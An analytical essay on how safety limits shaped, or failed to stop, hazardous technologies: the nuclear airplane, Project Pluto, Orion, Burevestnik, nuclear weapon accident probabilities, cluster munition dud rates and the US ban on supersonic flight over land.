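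Designers saved weight by dividing the shield between the reactor and the crew. Radiation not heading toward the crew could then escape, exposing the rest of the airplane and anyone who approached it on the ground. In 1959 the office of Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, complained that the program had spent heavily on side issues. One was testing how tires, oils, insulation and electronics withstood radiation they would meet only in an airplane with a divided shield.

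General Electric and Pratt & Whitney worked on different engines. In General Electric's, air flowed straight through the reactor and out of the exhaust, carrying with it any radioactive material that leaked from the fuel. This release was a problem even in ground tests. In June 1956 the company told the AEC that it was highly uncertain whether the filter chosen for a test stand in Idaho would work, and the AEC stopped the filter project in August.

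Pratt & Whitney planned to carry heat from the reactor to the engine in liquid metal, which would keep leaks from the fuel out of the exhaust. It also allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield. But this engine was the less developed of the two. In 1959 the AEC noted that nobody had used this coolant in a reactor, that the structural alloy was still under development, and that Pratt & Whitney had never built or operated a reactor.

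Convair, an aircraft manufacturer, flew a small reactor in a modified B-36 bomber to study shielding, but it did not power the airplane. The crew first flew with the reactor running in September 1955, and the 47th and last flight was in March 1957. The flights showed that a shielded crew could work near a reactor of about one megawatt. The engineers planned to use 60 megawatts just to investigate the problems of a bomber's reactor. If radiation rises in proportion to power, 60 times the power requires nearly two more layers of shielding that each cut radiation tenfold.

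### Where a reactor could crash

A crash was a harder problem than the crew's radiation dose, because it would expose people who had not agreed to fly. The AEC's formula from the 1940s gives an exclusion radius of about 2.4 miles for a 60-megawatt reactor. An airplane flying at 550 miles an hour covers that distance in 16 seconds, so the government would have had to clear a strip nearly five miles wide under the whole route to follow the rule.

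In 1952 the AEC agreed that the Air Force could build a flight test base at its remote reactor station in Idaho. The Air Force spent about $780,000 on plans and designs, including a runway. Then, as GAO recounts, the advice changed:

- In April 1957 a Pentagon study group said that, because of the known contamination hazards, the runway should not go in Idaho, at Edwards Air Force Base in California or at any similar active base.
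- In July 1957 the Air Force still believed that it could make limited flights from Idaho, under rigid controls, "without unwarranted risk to the public".
- In December 1957 a committee on hazards advised against peacetime test flights over the continental United States if a crash could release a significant amount of fission products. It wanted flights over the ocean, from a coastal or island base.
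- In December 1958 the AEC commissioners unanimously refused to allow test flights from any AEC site.

The Pentagon's research office did not learn of the refusal until September 1959, 26 months after the military had asked for a decision. GAO attributes the delay mainly to the question of radiation hazards. Meanwhile, analysts used the Air Force's accident record with experimental aircraft to estimate how likely the nuclear airplane was to crash.

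These decisions changed the scope of the tests but still allowed them. An airplane that crashed at sea would still contaminate the water but would harm far fewer people than one that crashed in a town. In February 1960 York's office expected to need "an acceptable base" for test flights after 1962, but the program ended before anyone had to find one.

### Why Kennedy canceled it

In March 1961, President Kennedy proposed ending the program. He wrote in the *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) that he did so because the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote" and the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. He did not mention radiation or crashes.

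Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reports that several manufacturers protested, and LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) reports that General Electric disputed both of Kennedy's reasons. General Electric was one of the program's largest contractors, so it had a lot to lose. But officials had doubted the program before Kennedy did. In July 1959 York's office had written that the military could not depend on a nuclear airplane for important missions before about 1970. It also thought the program was at least four years away from flying with an engine and reactor that could "just barely fly". The last budget before Kennedy took office had already halved the program.

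A safety requirement probably did not end the nuclear airplane. The AEC's refusal was binding, but it applied only to the agency's own sites, and nobody had built a nuclear airplane to test against a requirement. Better evidence is that, in the same message, Kennedy cut the B-70 bomber from a full weapon program to a few prototypes. The B-70 was to fly at three times the speed of sound on ordinary fuel, but he argued that missiles would do its work more cheaply and survive an attack better. If a bomber with no radiation problem could not compete with missiles, looser radiation rules would probably not have saved the nuclear one.

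The need to protect the crew did contribute indirectly. An airplane that carries 100,000 pounds of shielding can carry fewer bombs and needs a more powerful reactor, which needs more shielding. In 1956 the Air Force gave up its first plan for a nuclear bomber, whose expected weight had become too great and supersonic range too short. But the head of the program blamed the reactor materials then available and did not mention the shield.

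### Project Pluto

A missile has no crew, so the designers of Project Pluto could leave out most of the radiation shielding. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that their missile needed only a few thousand pounds of it, to protect the electronics and the bombs. They planned a cruise missile that would fly at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet, and drop nuclear bombs on several targets. Its engine was a ramjet, which uses the missile's speed to compress incoming air. A reactor would heat the air, which would then rush out of the back and push the missile forward.

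The people under its path would have had no such protection. The Nevada National Security Site (2023), which hosted the ground tests, writes that the missile would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate" people along its route before it dropped any bombs. Flying at 2,300 miles an hour and an altitude of 500 feet, it would be within 1,000 feet of someone directly below for only about half a second, but its reactor of about 500 megawatts would be nearly unshielded.

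The fuel elements also released radioactive particles into the exhaust. The magazine, which strongly favored the project, repeated a claim that these would not endanger anyone because a fast missile would scatter them over a very large area. But if harm is proportional to dose, spreading the same particles over ten times as many people gives each person a tenth of the risk, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. The claim also did not cover radiation directly from the reactor.

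On the ground, the engineers could keep their distance from the reactors, called Tory. They tested them on eight square miles of Nevada desert, ran them from a distant control building, and moved them on an automated railroad because the reactors became too radioactive to approach. The first Tory ran for a few seconds on May 14, 1961.

Barnett's *Tory IIC Test Operations* (1965) describes the later tests. The staff first ran 82 major tests of the equipment, which blew heated air at up to 2,000 pounds a second to simulate flight. They found serious cracks in the hot air pipes, which took three months to repair. During a low-power run on May 7, 1964, a faulty pressure switch made one of the reactor's control devices shut down. The other control devices moved to compensate, as designed, but in the excitement someone shut the reactor down by hand. On May 20 the reactor ran successfully at its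 design conditions. According to the Nevada National Security Site, it produced 513 megawatts for five minutes, equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust.

A fault like the one on May 7 would have been much more dangerous in flight. At its planned speed, Pluto could have crossed the United States in little more than an hour, and it could not land because it was designed to fly only once. At the end of a mission it would burn up at its target or sink in the ocean on command. For test flights, planners considered flying it in loops over the Pacific near Wake Island and then sinking it in deep water, or flying it on a cable in Nevada. The first plan would have left a used reactor on the seabed after every test, and in the second the missile could have broken loose and headed for a city. Wikipedia's *Project Pluto* also notes that flight tests were difficult to plan at a time when people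 were becoming more worried about radioactivity in the air.

The government canceled Pluto on July 1, 1964, six weeks after the successful test and at a total cost of $260 million. The debates in Congress that spring show little sign that safety was decisive. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted flight tests and threatened to end the program unless the Pentagon decided to hold them. The House Appropriations Committee then cut the money to $1 million, enough to put the project into storage, because the military had no requirement for such an engine. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought that the existing ballistic missiles would be invulnerable for a long time and that new strategic weapons were mostly wasteful.

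No formal safety rule prohibited the missile, and the reactor had passed its tests. Safety concerns probably made the weapon less attractive to the military, because a missile launched toward the Soviet Union might have to fly low over friendly countries. The Nevada National Security Site reports that some in the military worried about the danger to allies. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* says that officials also considered the weapon too provocative. But ballistic missiles could reach the same targets without exposing people along the route to radiation, and Pluto would have struggled to compete with them even if its exhaust had not been radioactive.

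### Project Orion

Project Orion began in 1958 at General Atomic in San Diego as a plan to propel a spacecraft with nuclear explosions. Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear bombs at Los Alamos, led the project, and the physicist Freeman Dyson took leave from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to work on it. The ship would eject a small bomb behind it, the blast would strike a thick metal plate, and huge shock absorbers would smooth the push for the crew. It would repeat this hundreds of times on the way to orbit.

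Orion could protect its crew more easily than the nuclear airplane could. The design worked best when it was large, and Dyson's group imagined a ship of about 4,000 tons, which could carry a heavy shield. But the first plans had it taking off from the ground in Nevada, so many of the bombs propelling it would have exploded in the atmosphere.

The estimate usually attributed to Dyson is that fallout from each launch would cause between a tenth of a death and one death from cancer, on average, somewhere in the world. Nobody could have checked this by observation. Suppose that one rem of radiation gives a person about a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer, and that harm is proportional to dose. One expected death then requires a total of 2,000 rem spread over everyone exposed. Divided among the three billion people alive in 1960, that is

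2,000 ÷ 3,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007 rem each,

or about as much as people receive from natural sources in a minute and a half. No instrument or health survey could find such an effect. The estimate also depends heavily on how much of the bombs' energy comes from fission, which produces most of the fallout, and on whether such tiny doses do any harm at all.

Dyson and the others looked for ways to reduce the number:

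- Bombs that drew more of their energy from fusion would produce fewer fission products. Dyson worked on the idea in 1959, but nobody had such a bomb.
- A launch pad covered with steel or graphite would keep the first explosions from sucking up soil, which falls back nearby as radioactive dust.
- A chemical rocket could lift a smaller Orion above most of the atmosphere before it set off its first bomb. In the project's last years, General Atomic studied versions for NASA's Saturn V rocket.

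All of these would have reduced the risk, and the last might have removed most of it. None could bring it to zero.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its preamble lists ending radioactive contamination among its aims, so it was partly a safety requirement, and a deterministic one, because it applied regardless of the amount of fallout. A bomb-propelled spacecraft that set off its first bomb far above the atmosphere was just as illegal as one that took off from Nevada. American negotiators had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, but gave it up to get an agreement.

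In 1960 Dyson argued publicly against a test ban, partly because new kinds of bombs would need tests. By 1963 he had changed his mind, and he testified to the Senate in favor of the treaty.

The project ended in 1965, nearly two years after the treaty. In *Death of a Project*, published in *Science* that year, Dyson held four groups responsible: the Defense Department, NASA's leaders, supporters of the test ban and the scientific community as a whole. The military had no use for such a large ship. NASA had already committed to chemical rockets and did not want to depend on bombs. Much of the project was secret, so most scientists knew little about it and did not defend it. Dyson wrote that the project's end was the first time in modern history that people had suppressed a major expansion of technology for political reasons.

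He was involved in the project and had a grievance, but Orion's funding is consistent with his account. The project received about $11 million over seven years, around 1 percent of what the government spent on the nuclear airplane. The Air Force would not keep funding Orion unless NASA shared the cost, and NASA declined.

Of the three programs, Orion is the one most plausibly stopped by a requirement, because the treaty was in force and no version of the ship could comply with it. But the project would also have needed a sponsor willing to spend billions, and it had not found one in the five years before the treaty, so Orion probably would not have flown even without the treaty.

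Dyson judged the project more harshly in his 1979 memoir, *Disturbing the Universe*, calling the ship "a filthy creature" that left its radioactive mess behind wherever it went. He wrote that public standards on pollution had changed since 1958, and his own with them. When Orion began, three governments were exploding much larger bombs in the atmosphere, so its fallout would have been a small addition, but the same launch would have stood out after those tests stopped.

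### Burevestnik

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, later named Burevestnik, with practically unlimited range. In October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union once tested nuclear bombs. The distance and duration are Russia's own figures.

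If they are right, Burevestnik averaged about 580 miles an hour, a quarter of Pluto's planned speed. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a missile of the same size flying at the same height would need about a sixtieth of Pluto's power. Burevestnik therefore probably has a much smaller reactor, with fewer fission products to release. Russia has not published enough about the engine for outsiders to calculate what comes out of the exhaust.

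In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. An American diplomat later told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Pluto's planners had reason to fear this kind of accident, since the plan to sink Pluto in the ocean after each test would have left similar wreckage underwater.

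The Russian program supports the view that Pluto was cancelled more for lack of military demand than for safety. In 1964 Pluto's supporters stressed that no defense against ballistic missiles could stop it, but the United States had little reason to pay for that advantage while its ballistic missiles could get through. Putin presented Burevestnik as an answer to American missile defenses. Russia had a stronger motive and accepted risks that the United States never had to decide on. The comparison is loose, since Russia in 2018 differed from the United States in 1964 in many other ways.

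Nobody has shown that Burevestnik releases no radioactive material or that it could crash without contaminating the ground, so it is not evidence that a flying reactor can meet a strict limit on radiation. The claim that "no design could meet it" is about a particular requirement, and a government that never adopts that requirement can go ahead with the same design. The 1963 treaty likewise binds only the countries that accept it. France and China did not sign it and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Any country that did sign can withdraw on three months' notice.

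The people at risk may have no say in which requirement applies. Consolidated Edison needed an AEC license to build in Queens, and residents could petition their government to refuse it. Norwegians near the Russian border can measure the radioactivity that reaches them from a missile test, but their government cannot refuse permission for the flight.

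## Accident and dud limits for weapons

Through much of the 1960s, the United States kept bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board. The military wanted these weapons always to explode when the president ordered it and never to explode otherwise. These demands conflict because any safeguard that can block an accidental explosion can also block an intended one, and any bomb that can explode carries some risk of exploding by accident.

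### From "never" to one in a million

Officials had tried before to set a numerical limit instead of requiring that accidents never happen. In 1955 a military study proposed an acceptable number of accidental nuclear explosions per year, based on how often ordinary disasters happened. Its peacetime figures were about a tenth of its wartime ones. The study acknowledged that its figures were debatable and that the comparison with ordinary disasters ignored how the public would react.

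Later the limit was one in a million per weapon, but it was unclear whether this meant per year or over the weapon's whole life. The country had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each just met a yearly limit, the chance of at least one accidental explosion would have been about 3 percent a year. If the limit covered a 20-year service life, the chance would have been about 0.15 percent a year.

Several accidents made nuclear weapon safety an urgent concern. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell in conditions that partly resembled an intended drop. In 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and in January 1968 a third crashed near Thule, Greenland. At Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

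Less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske set new limits. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the Pentagon in its dealings with the AEC. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces the limits from Walske's letters of March and April 1968:

- In normal storage and operation, before anyone gives the signal to arm or launch it, a weapon may have no more than a one in a billion chance of exploding prematurely during its lifetime.
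- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, the chance may be no more than one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive in a weapon goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT may be no more than one in a million.

For 30,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total chance of a nuclear explosion of about 3 in 100,000 over their service life. The second does not limit the number of accidents. If 50 weapons were in accidents, it would allow a total chance of 1 in 20,000. The military reduced the number of accidents separately, by ending the airborne alert flights in 1968.

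A zero chance of accidental explosion could not have served as a design limit, because no working weapon can meet it and no test can confirm it. The written safety standards still required measures to "prevent" accidental explosions, but a 1990 order from the Department of Energy, which had taken over weapons work from the AEC, defined "prevent" as minimizing the possibility rather than as "absolute assurance". Changing the form of the requirement relaxed it on paper, but the numerical limits were probably more demanding in practice, because engineers now had to make a specific case for how a weapon would behave in a fire and could not do so for many existing weapons.

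### How the laboratories argued that weapons complied

Confirming the accident limit directly would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, but this is weak evidence that weapons meet such a low limit. Even 100 serious accidents without a nuclear explosion would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of one is below about 3 percent per accident.

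The weapons laboratories therefore based their argument on parts they could test. Experience had shown that ordinary electrical components behave unpredictably when a fire or crash damages them, so in 1972 Sandia National Laboratories developed a system that made safety depend on a few special barriers instead. According to the House committee's expert panel, tests and analysis gave confidence that a single barrier would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. If two such barriers are independent, both fail in fewer than one in a million accidents, which meets the limit.

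Showing that a barrier fails no more than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a component but not for a whole weapon in a burning airplane.

As with a reactor's backup pumps, the calculation is wrong if one event can defeat both barriers. If one accident in 100,000 defeats both, the overall chance of failure is about 11 times the limit. Designers tried to prevent this by using different kinds of barriers and adding a feature meant to disable the weapon before an extreme accident could overcome them. These precautions are sensible, but nobody can test them against every possible accident.

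The panel accepted the method but acknowledged that it "remains physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a risk is as low as one in a million or one in a billion. An analysis could also mislead, as a recent example had shown. Until the late 1980s, computers could simulate a detonation only in two dimensions. Faster machines then made three-dimensional calculations possible, and these showed that some warheads in the stockpile had a greater risk of accidental detonation than previously believed.

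The panel recommended mostly organizational changes. It wanted a "red team" from outside the design group to look for overlooked dangers in every weapon, and it wanted those who said a weapon was safe to have to prove it. It also wanted the laboratories to collect more test data before they chose a design.

### Nuclear weapons that fell short

In 1990, after safety problems with several weapons became public, Congress appointed a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University. The panel found that only 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern safety system that Sandia had developed 18 years earlier. The other weapons did not meet the 1968 limits and were waiting to be retired or modified.

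The limits were binding on new designs but were closer to a goal for older weapons. These older weapons stayed in service because the Pentagon's policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and during the Cold War the operational requirements usually took priority. Improving old weapons also competed with new weapons for funding. In 1985, a presidential task group complained that the government had known how to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but had not started modifying weapons until 1984.

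The panel worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while they stood ready on runways. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine start, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public, but kept it in reserve. The panel objected that people would bring out the reserve missiles in a crisis and handle them in a hurry.

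In 1983 the Navy chose a conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for its Trident II submarine missile, although a type much less likely to go off in an accident was available. The safer explosive was bulkier, so using it would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or accepting somewhat smaller yields. The Navy judged the safety benefit insignificant because submarines load their missiles at isolated bases. The panel found that the data needed for a credible analysis of whether the W88 met the limits did not exist, and asked the government to consider a redesign.

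The Navy kept the W88, which is still in service. Many older weapons were retired, but arms reductions after the Cold War were at least as important a reason as the safety limits. Bringing the remaining weapons up to modern standards would have taken an estimated 10 to 20 nuclear test explosions, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, judged that retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns. It considered the weapons the United States planned to keep to be fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion, but not against scattering plutonium. In 1990 the government had no numerical limit for plutonium scattering.

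### Bomblets that do not explode

The limit on cluster munitions is much easier to test than the limits on nuclear weapons, and designs failed to meet it. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Some are duds, which do not explode when they land but can kill people who step on them or pick them up decades later. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites a Red Cross estimate that American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left 9 to 27 million unexploded bomblets in Laos, which have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

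Some manufacturers put the dud rate of their bomblets at 2 to 5 percent, while specialists who clear battlefields often report 10 to 30 percent. The two groups measure different things. Many bomblets have a simple impact fuze that works best when a new bomblet hits hard ground squarely. In war, bomblets may have been stored for decades, and they can sink into mud, catch in trees, damage each other after release or land at an angle that does not trigger the fuze. For example, a type of bomblet that fails 1 percent of the time on hard ground and 10 percent in mud will fail 4 percent of the time on average over a target area that is one-third mud.

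Even small dud rates matter because the numbers of bomblets are so large. One type of rocket that the United States has used carries 644 bomblets, according to StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2025), so a salvo of 12 scatters 7,728.

| Dud rate | Duds left by one salvo |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 77 |
| 5 percent | about 386 |
| 16 percent | about 1,236 |

The bomblets would need a dud rate below about 0.013 percent to leave less than one dud per salvo on average, so a limit of 1 percent still allows a substantial hazard. American and British forces used an estimated 1.8 to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A dud rate of 1 percent would have left up to 20,000 duds, while the rates that clearance specialists report would have left between 180,000 and 600,000.

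### The 1 percent limit

The United States adopted the 1 percent limit in stages. In January 2001 William Cohen, the secretary of defense, directed that bomblets entering full production from fiscal year 2005 on should work at least 99 percent of the time. The services could keep their existing stock, which was enormous. According to a Pentagon report that Human Rights Watch described in 2005, the American stockpile held about 728.5 million bomblets, and cluster munitions made up more than 80 percent of the Army's fire support capability.

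In June 2008 the Pentagon extended the limit from purchases to use. After 2018, American forces would be allowed to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, and no commander would be able to waive the rule. Until then, a senior regional commander had to approve any use of munitions that did not comply. In 2009 Congress applied the same limit to exports and required munitions to meet it "across the range of intended operational environments", which, taken literally, includes mud and trees as well as test ranges.

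Meeting the limit was harder than demonstrating that a weapon met it. A test of about 300 bomblets with no duds would support the limit at 95 percent confidence, and a single salvo releases thousands. The Army's guided rocket with a bomblet warhead had a dud rate of up to 5 percent in tests. In December 2008, six months after the new policy, the Army decided to stop buying that warhead and began looking for alternatives. It eventually fielded a warhead with no bomblets. The new warhead explodes once and scatters metal fragments over the target, so each rocket can leave at most one dud instead of hundreds. The Air Force already had a bomb with vehicle-sensing submunitions that, by the Air Force's figures, met the limit.

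The Army did not have replacements for most of its artillery shells by 2017. On November 30 of that year, 13 months before the deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan reversed the policy. Commanders could again use older munitions in extreme situations, and the military would keep them until it had enough better ones, with no deadline. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent limit or have "advanced features to minimize the risks" of unexploded bomblets. This relaxed the limit for new weapons as well as old ones, because a maker could now comply by installing a feature, such as one that disables a bomblet after a set time, without showing how many duds would remain.

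Shanahan's memorandum gave two reasons. Potential enemies had become more capable, and several years of tight budgets had "under-invested in replacement systems". The second reason is an admission that the Pentagon missed the deadline partly by choice. Engineers were able to meet the limit for at least one weapon, the guided rocket, by giving up bomblets. For the rest of the stockpile, the Pentagon could not afford to meet the limit on the budget it had set, but this does not show that meeting it was impossible.

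### Banning the class

While the Pentagon was writing its 2008 policy, Norway was leading negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Countries agreed the treaty in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010. Instead of setting a permitted dud rate, it bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of nearly all cluster munitions. It exempts only weapons with a few large submunitions, each of which must find a single target and be able to destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

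Banning a class of weapons avoids disputes over test conditions. Two honest laboratories can disagree about a shell's dud rate by a factor of ten, but an inspector can count its submunitions. However, a ban based on the number of submunitions also forbids designs that exceed the limit but produce very few duds, much as the 1963 test ban treaty forbade Orion regardless of how little fallout it would have produced.

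Countries that joined the treaty have largely complied. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), which summarizes the annual report of the coalition campaigning for the ban, reports that 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, 179 million bomblets in total. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country after joining. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, so the treaty mostly binds countries that were willing to do without these weapons.

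In March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first country to leave the treaty. Vanuatu joined that September, bringing the number of parties to 112. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

The United States has also started buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 the Army gave Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, a contract without competition for a new 155-millimeter artillery shell with submunitions. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a ceiling of $829.1 million, of which the Army had committed about $210.5 million. Under the 2017 policy the new shell has to meet the 1 percent limit or have the advanced features, so the purchase does not by itself mean that the United States has abandoned the standard.

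Transfers of old stock depart more clearly from the export limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) describes American transfers to Ukraine that began in July 2023, for which President Biden waived the limit. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. Handicap International notes that one of the private companies involved is from Bulgaria, a party to the treaty.

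### The case for relaxing the limit, and the reply

The military argument for cluster munitions is that they are useful against targets a single warhead handles badly, such as massed troops, vehicles spread over a wide area, or a battery whose exact position is unknown. One cluster munition can hit many such targets, so a smaller force can hold off a larger one with fewer guns and aircraft. Shanahan and the American commander in the Pacific had a war with North Korea in mind. American officials add that without cluster munitions, armies would fire more ordinary shells and rockets and destroy more buildings and roads. That could be true in some battles, but it counts only the damage done during the fighting, not the harm duds do afterward.

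Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions*, reply that a wide range of more accurate and reliable weapons has become available since the Cold War, when production of cluster munitions peaked. This is persuasive for an army that knows where its targets are and has enough guided weapons, but less so for a country like Ukraine that is short of ammunition in a long war. Ukraine is also using cluster munitions largely on its own territory, where its citizens will live with the duds, so it has more reason to weigh the harm than a country bombing foreign territory.

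Campaigners also fear that each exception weakens the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) calls on the treaty's members to act together, and Humanity & Inclusion (2026) argues that Lithuania's departure weakens the norm against weapons whose duds act like landmines. No other country has followed Lithuania in leaving the treaty so far, but one departure and a year and a half are too little evidence to judge the effect on the ban.

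A limit on dud rates addresses only the casualties caused by bomblets that fail to explode during an attack. Handicap International's summary records 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, and civilians made up 87 percent of those whose status was known. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117. A dud rate of zero would have prevented at most 11 percent of the casualties, and might have increased the number caused by attacks, since every dud would have exploded during the attack. After a war ends, leftover bomblets cause most of the casualties. In Laos, they are still injuring people more than 50 years after the bombing stopped.

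## Supersonic airliners over land

In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its territory. The ban protects people mainly from noise, fright and broken windows, and hardly at all from death. But it still limits harm, and no supersonic airliner of the time could meet it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wrote the ban, could measure sonic booms far more easily than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could measure the risk of a core melt, but nobody knew how strong a boom people would accept.

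### How a sonic boom forms

An airplane creates a disturbance in the air that spreads at the speed of sound, which is about 760 miles an hour in mild air near the ground and 660 in the cold air where jets cruise. An airplane's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Below Mach 1, the disturbance travels ahead of the airplane, but above Mach 1 the airplane outruns it, and the disturbances pile up into shock waves. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the shock waves from different parts of the aircraft usually merge on the way down into two, one at the nose and one at the tail. At the ground, the pressure jumps within a few thousandths of a second, falls steadily to below normal, and jumps back to normal.

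A supersonic airplane trails shock waves in a cone, and people hear a boom when the edge of the cone sweeps over them. The airplane therefore makes a boom for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it passes Mach 1. The boom from an airplane at 50,000 feet covers a strip roughly 50 miles wide. One supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would expose about 120,000 square miles, an area larger than Arizona.

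Engineers measure the strength of a sonic boom by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Concorde, the British and French airliner that cruised at Mach 2, produced roughly 2 pounds. That is a thousandth of normal air pressure, about the change from walking down two or three floors. A boom startles people and rattles windows because the change is so sudden.

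### The Oklahoma City tests

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963. It was to carry up to 300 passengers at up to three times the speed of sound. The government planned to limit the pressure of its sonic boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot in cruise and 2 pounds per square foot during acceleration, and wanted to know whether people could tolerate booms of that strength.

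From February to July 1964, Air Force jets made 1,253 booms over the Oklahoma City area, usually eight a day. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported what nearly 3,000 residents said in three rounds of interviews. The booms were weaker than planned at first and grew stronger:

| Period in 1964 | Median boom near the flight path (pounds per square foot) | More than a little annoyed | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
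|---|---|---|---|
| February to mid-April | 1.13 | 37% | over 90% |
| Mid-April to mid-June | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Mid-June to late July | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

The typical boom matched the strength planned for the airliner only in the last seven weeks, and by then more than a quarter of the people surveyed said they could not learn to accept it.

These percentages could be wrong in either direction. Borsky left out the 29 percent of residents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed. They reported less annoyance than others, so leaving them out made the city look more hostile. Residents may also have been more tolerant because almost a third had personal or family ties to aviation, the booms came only by day, and everyone could expect them to stop. Acceptance also depended heavily on people's beliefs. At the end, 92 percent of those who thought the airliner essential, local booms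 necessary and damage unlikely could accept the booms, compared with 57 percent of those who believed the opposite.

Complaints to the FAA were a poor measure of how many residents were annoyed. Fewer than 5 percent complained, but 70 percent did not know where to complain, and few thought it would do any good. For each seriously annoyed person who complained, about eleven did not.

The survey also found no strength below which booms stopped bothering people. In the first period, residents 12 to 16 miles from the flight path heard booms with a median of only 0.65 pounds, and 20 percent of them were still more than a little annoyed by the rattling of their houses. To set a limit, a regulator would first have had to decide what percentage of annoyed people was acceptable. Gordon Bain, who ran the supersonic airliner program at the FAA, and John Dunning, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences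 committee on sonic booms, acknowledged this in a commentary published with Borsky's findings. They asked how large a majority would have to find a boom acceptable before the government could call it acceptable to the public, but they did not answer the question.

Residents and engineers also disagreed about damage. Residents filed 4,530 claims, and about 40 percent of those surveyed thought the booms had harmed their homes. Engineers who monitored test houses saw no discernible damage, although they inferred that vibration had sped up hairline paint cracks in two of them. In related tests at White Sands, New Mexico, jets made 1,494 booms of 2 to 20 pounds over 16 structures. The FAA's *MMAC Celebrates 75 Years* reports that booms below 5 pounds did not visibly damage structurally sound buildings but probably cracked faulty walls and already weakened windows. In 1969 the government lost an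 appeal in a class action over damage that residents blamed on the tests.

The strength of each boom was hard to control. *Sonic-Boom Exposures During FAA Community-Response Studies* (Hilton, Huckel and colleagues, 1964) compared measured booms with calculated ones and found large differences, attributed mainly to the weather. For one type of aircraft, about 80 percent of booms directly under the flight path were weaker than predicted, but 1 in 100 was at least 1.5 times as strong as predicted. Five or ten miles to the side, about 1 in 100 was at least twice as strong as predicted. At eight flights a day, a pilot would unknowingly expose people there to such a boom about every 12 days.

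### The lost funding of 1971

Najeeb Halaby, who headed the FAA in 1965, concluded from the tests that a supersonic airliner could win public acceptance by the early 1970s, but opinion moved the other way. On May 31, 1968, a fighter broke the sound barrier 50 feet above the Air Force Academy in Colorado during a ceremony. According to NASA, the boom blew out 200 windows and injured a dozen people. A week later, the *New York Times* used the accident in an editorial against sonic booms, though it was poor evidence about airliners, which would produce a far weaker boom from ten miles up. In July, Congress directed the FAA to write standards for controlling aircraft noise and sonic booms.

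In April 1970 the FAA proposed to ban civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States. Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner the following spring, before the ban took effect and Boeing had finished a prototype. The Senate voted 51 to 46 against funding it in March 1971. In May the House tried to revive the project, but the Senate refused.

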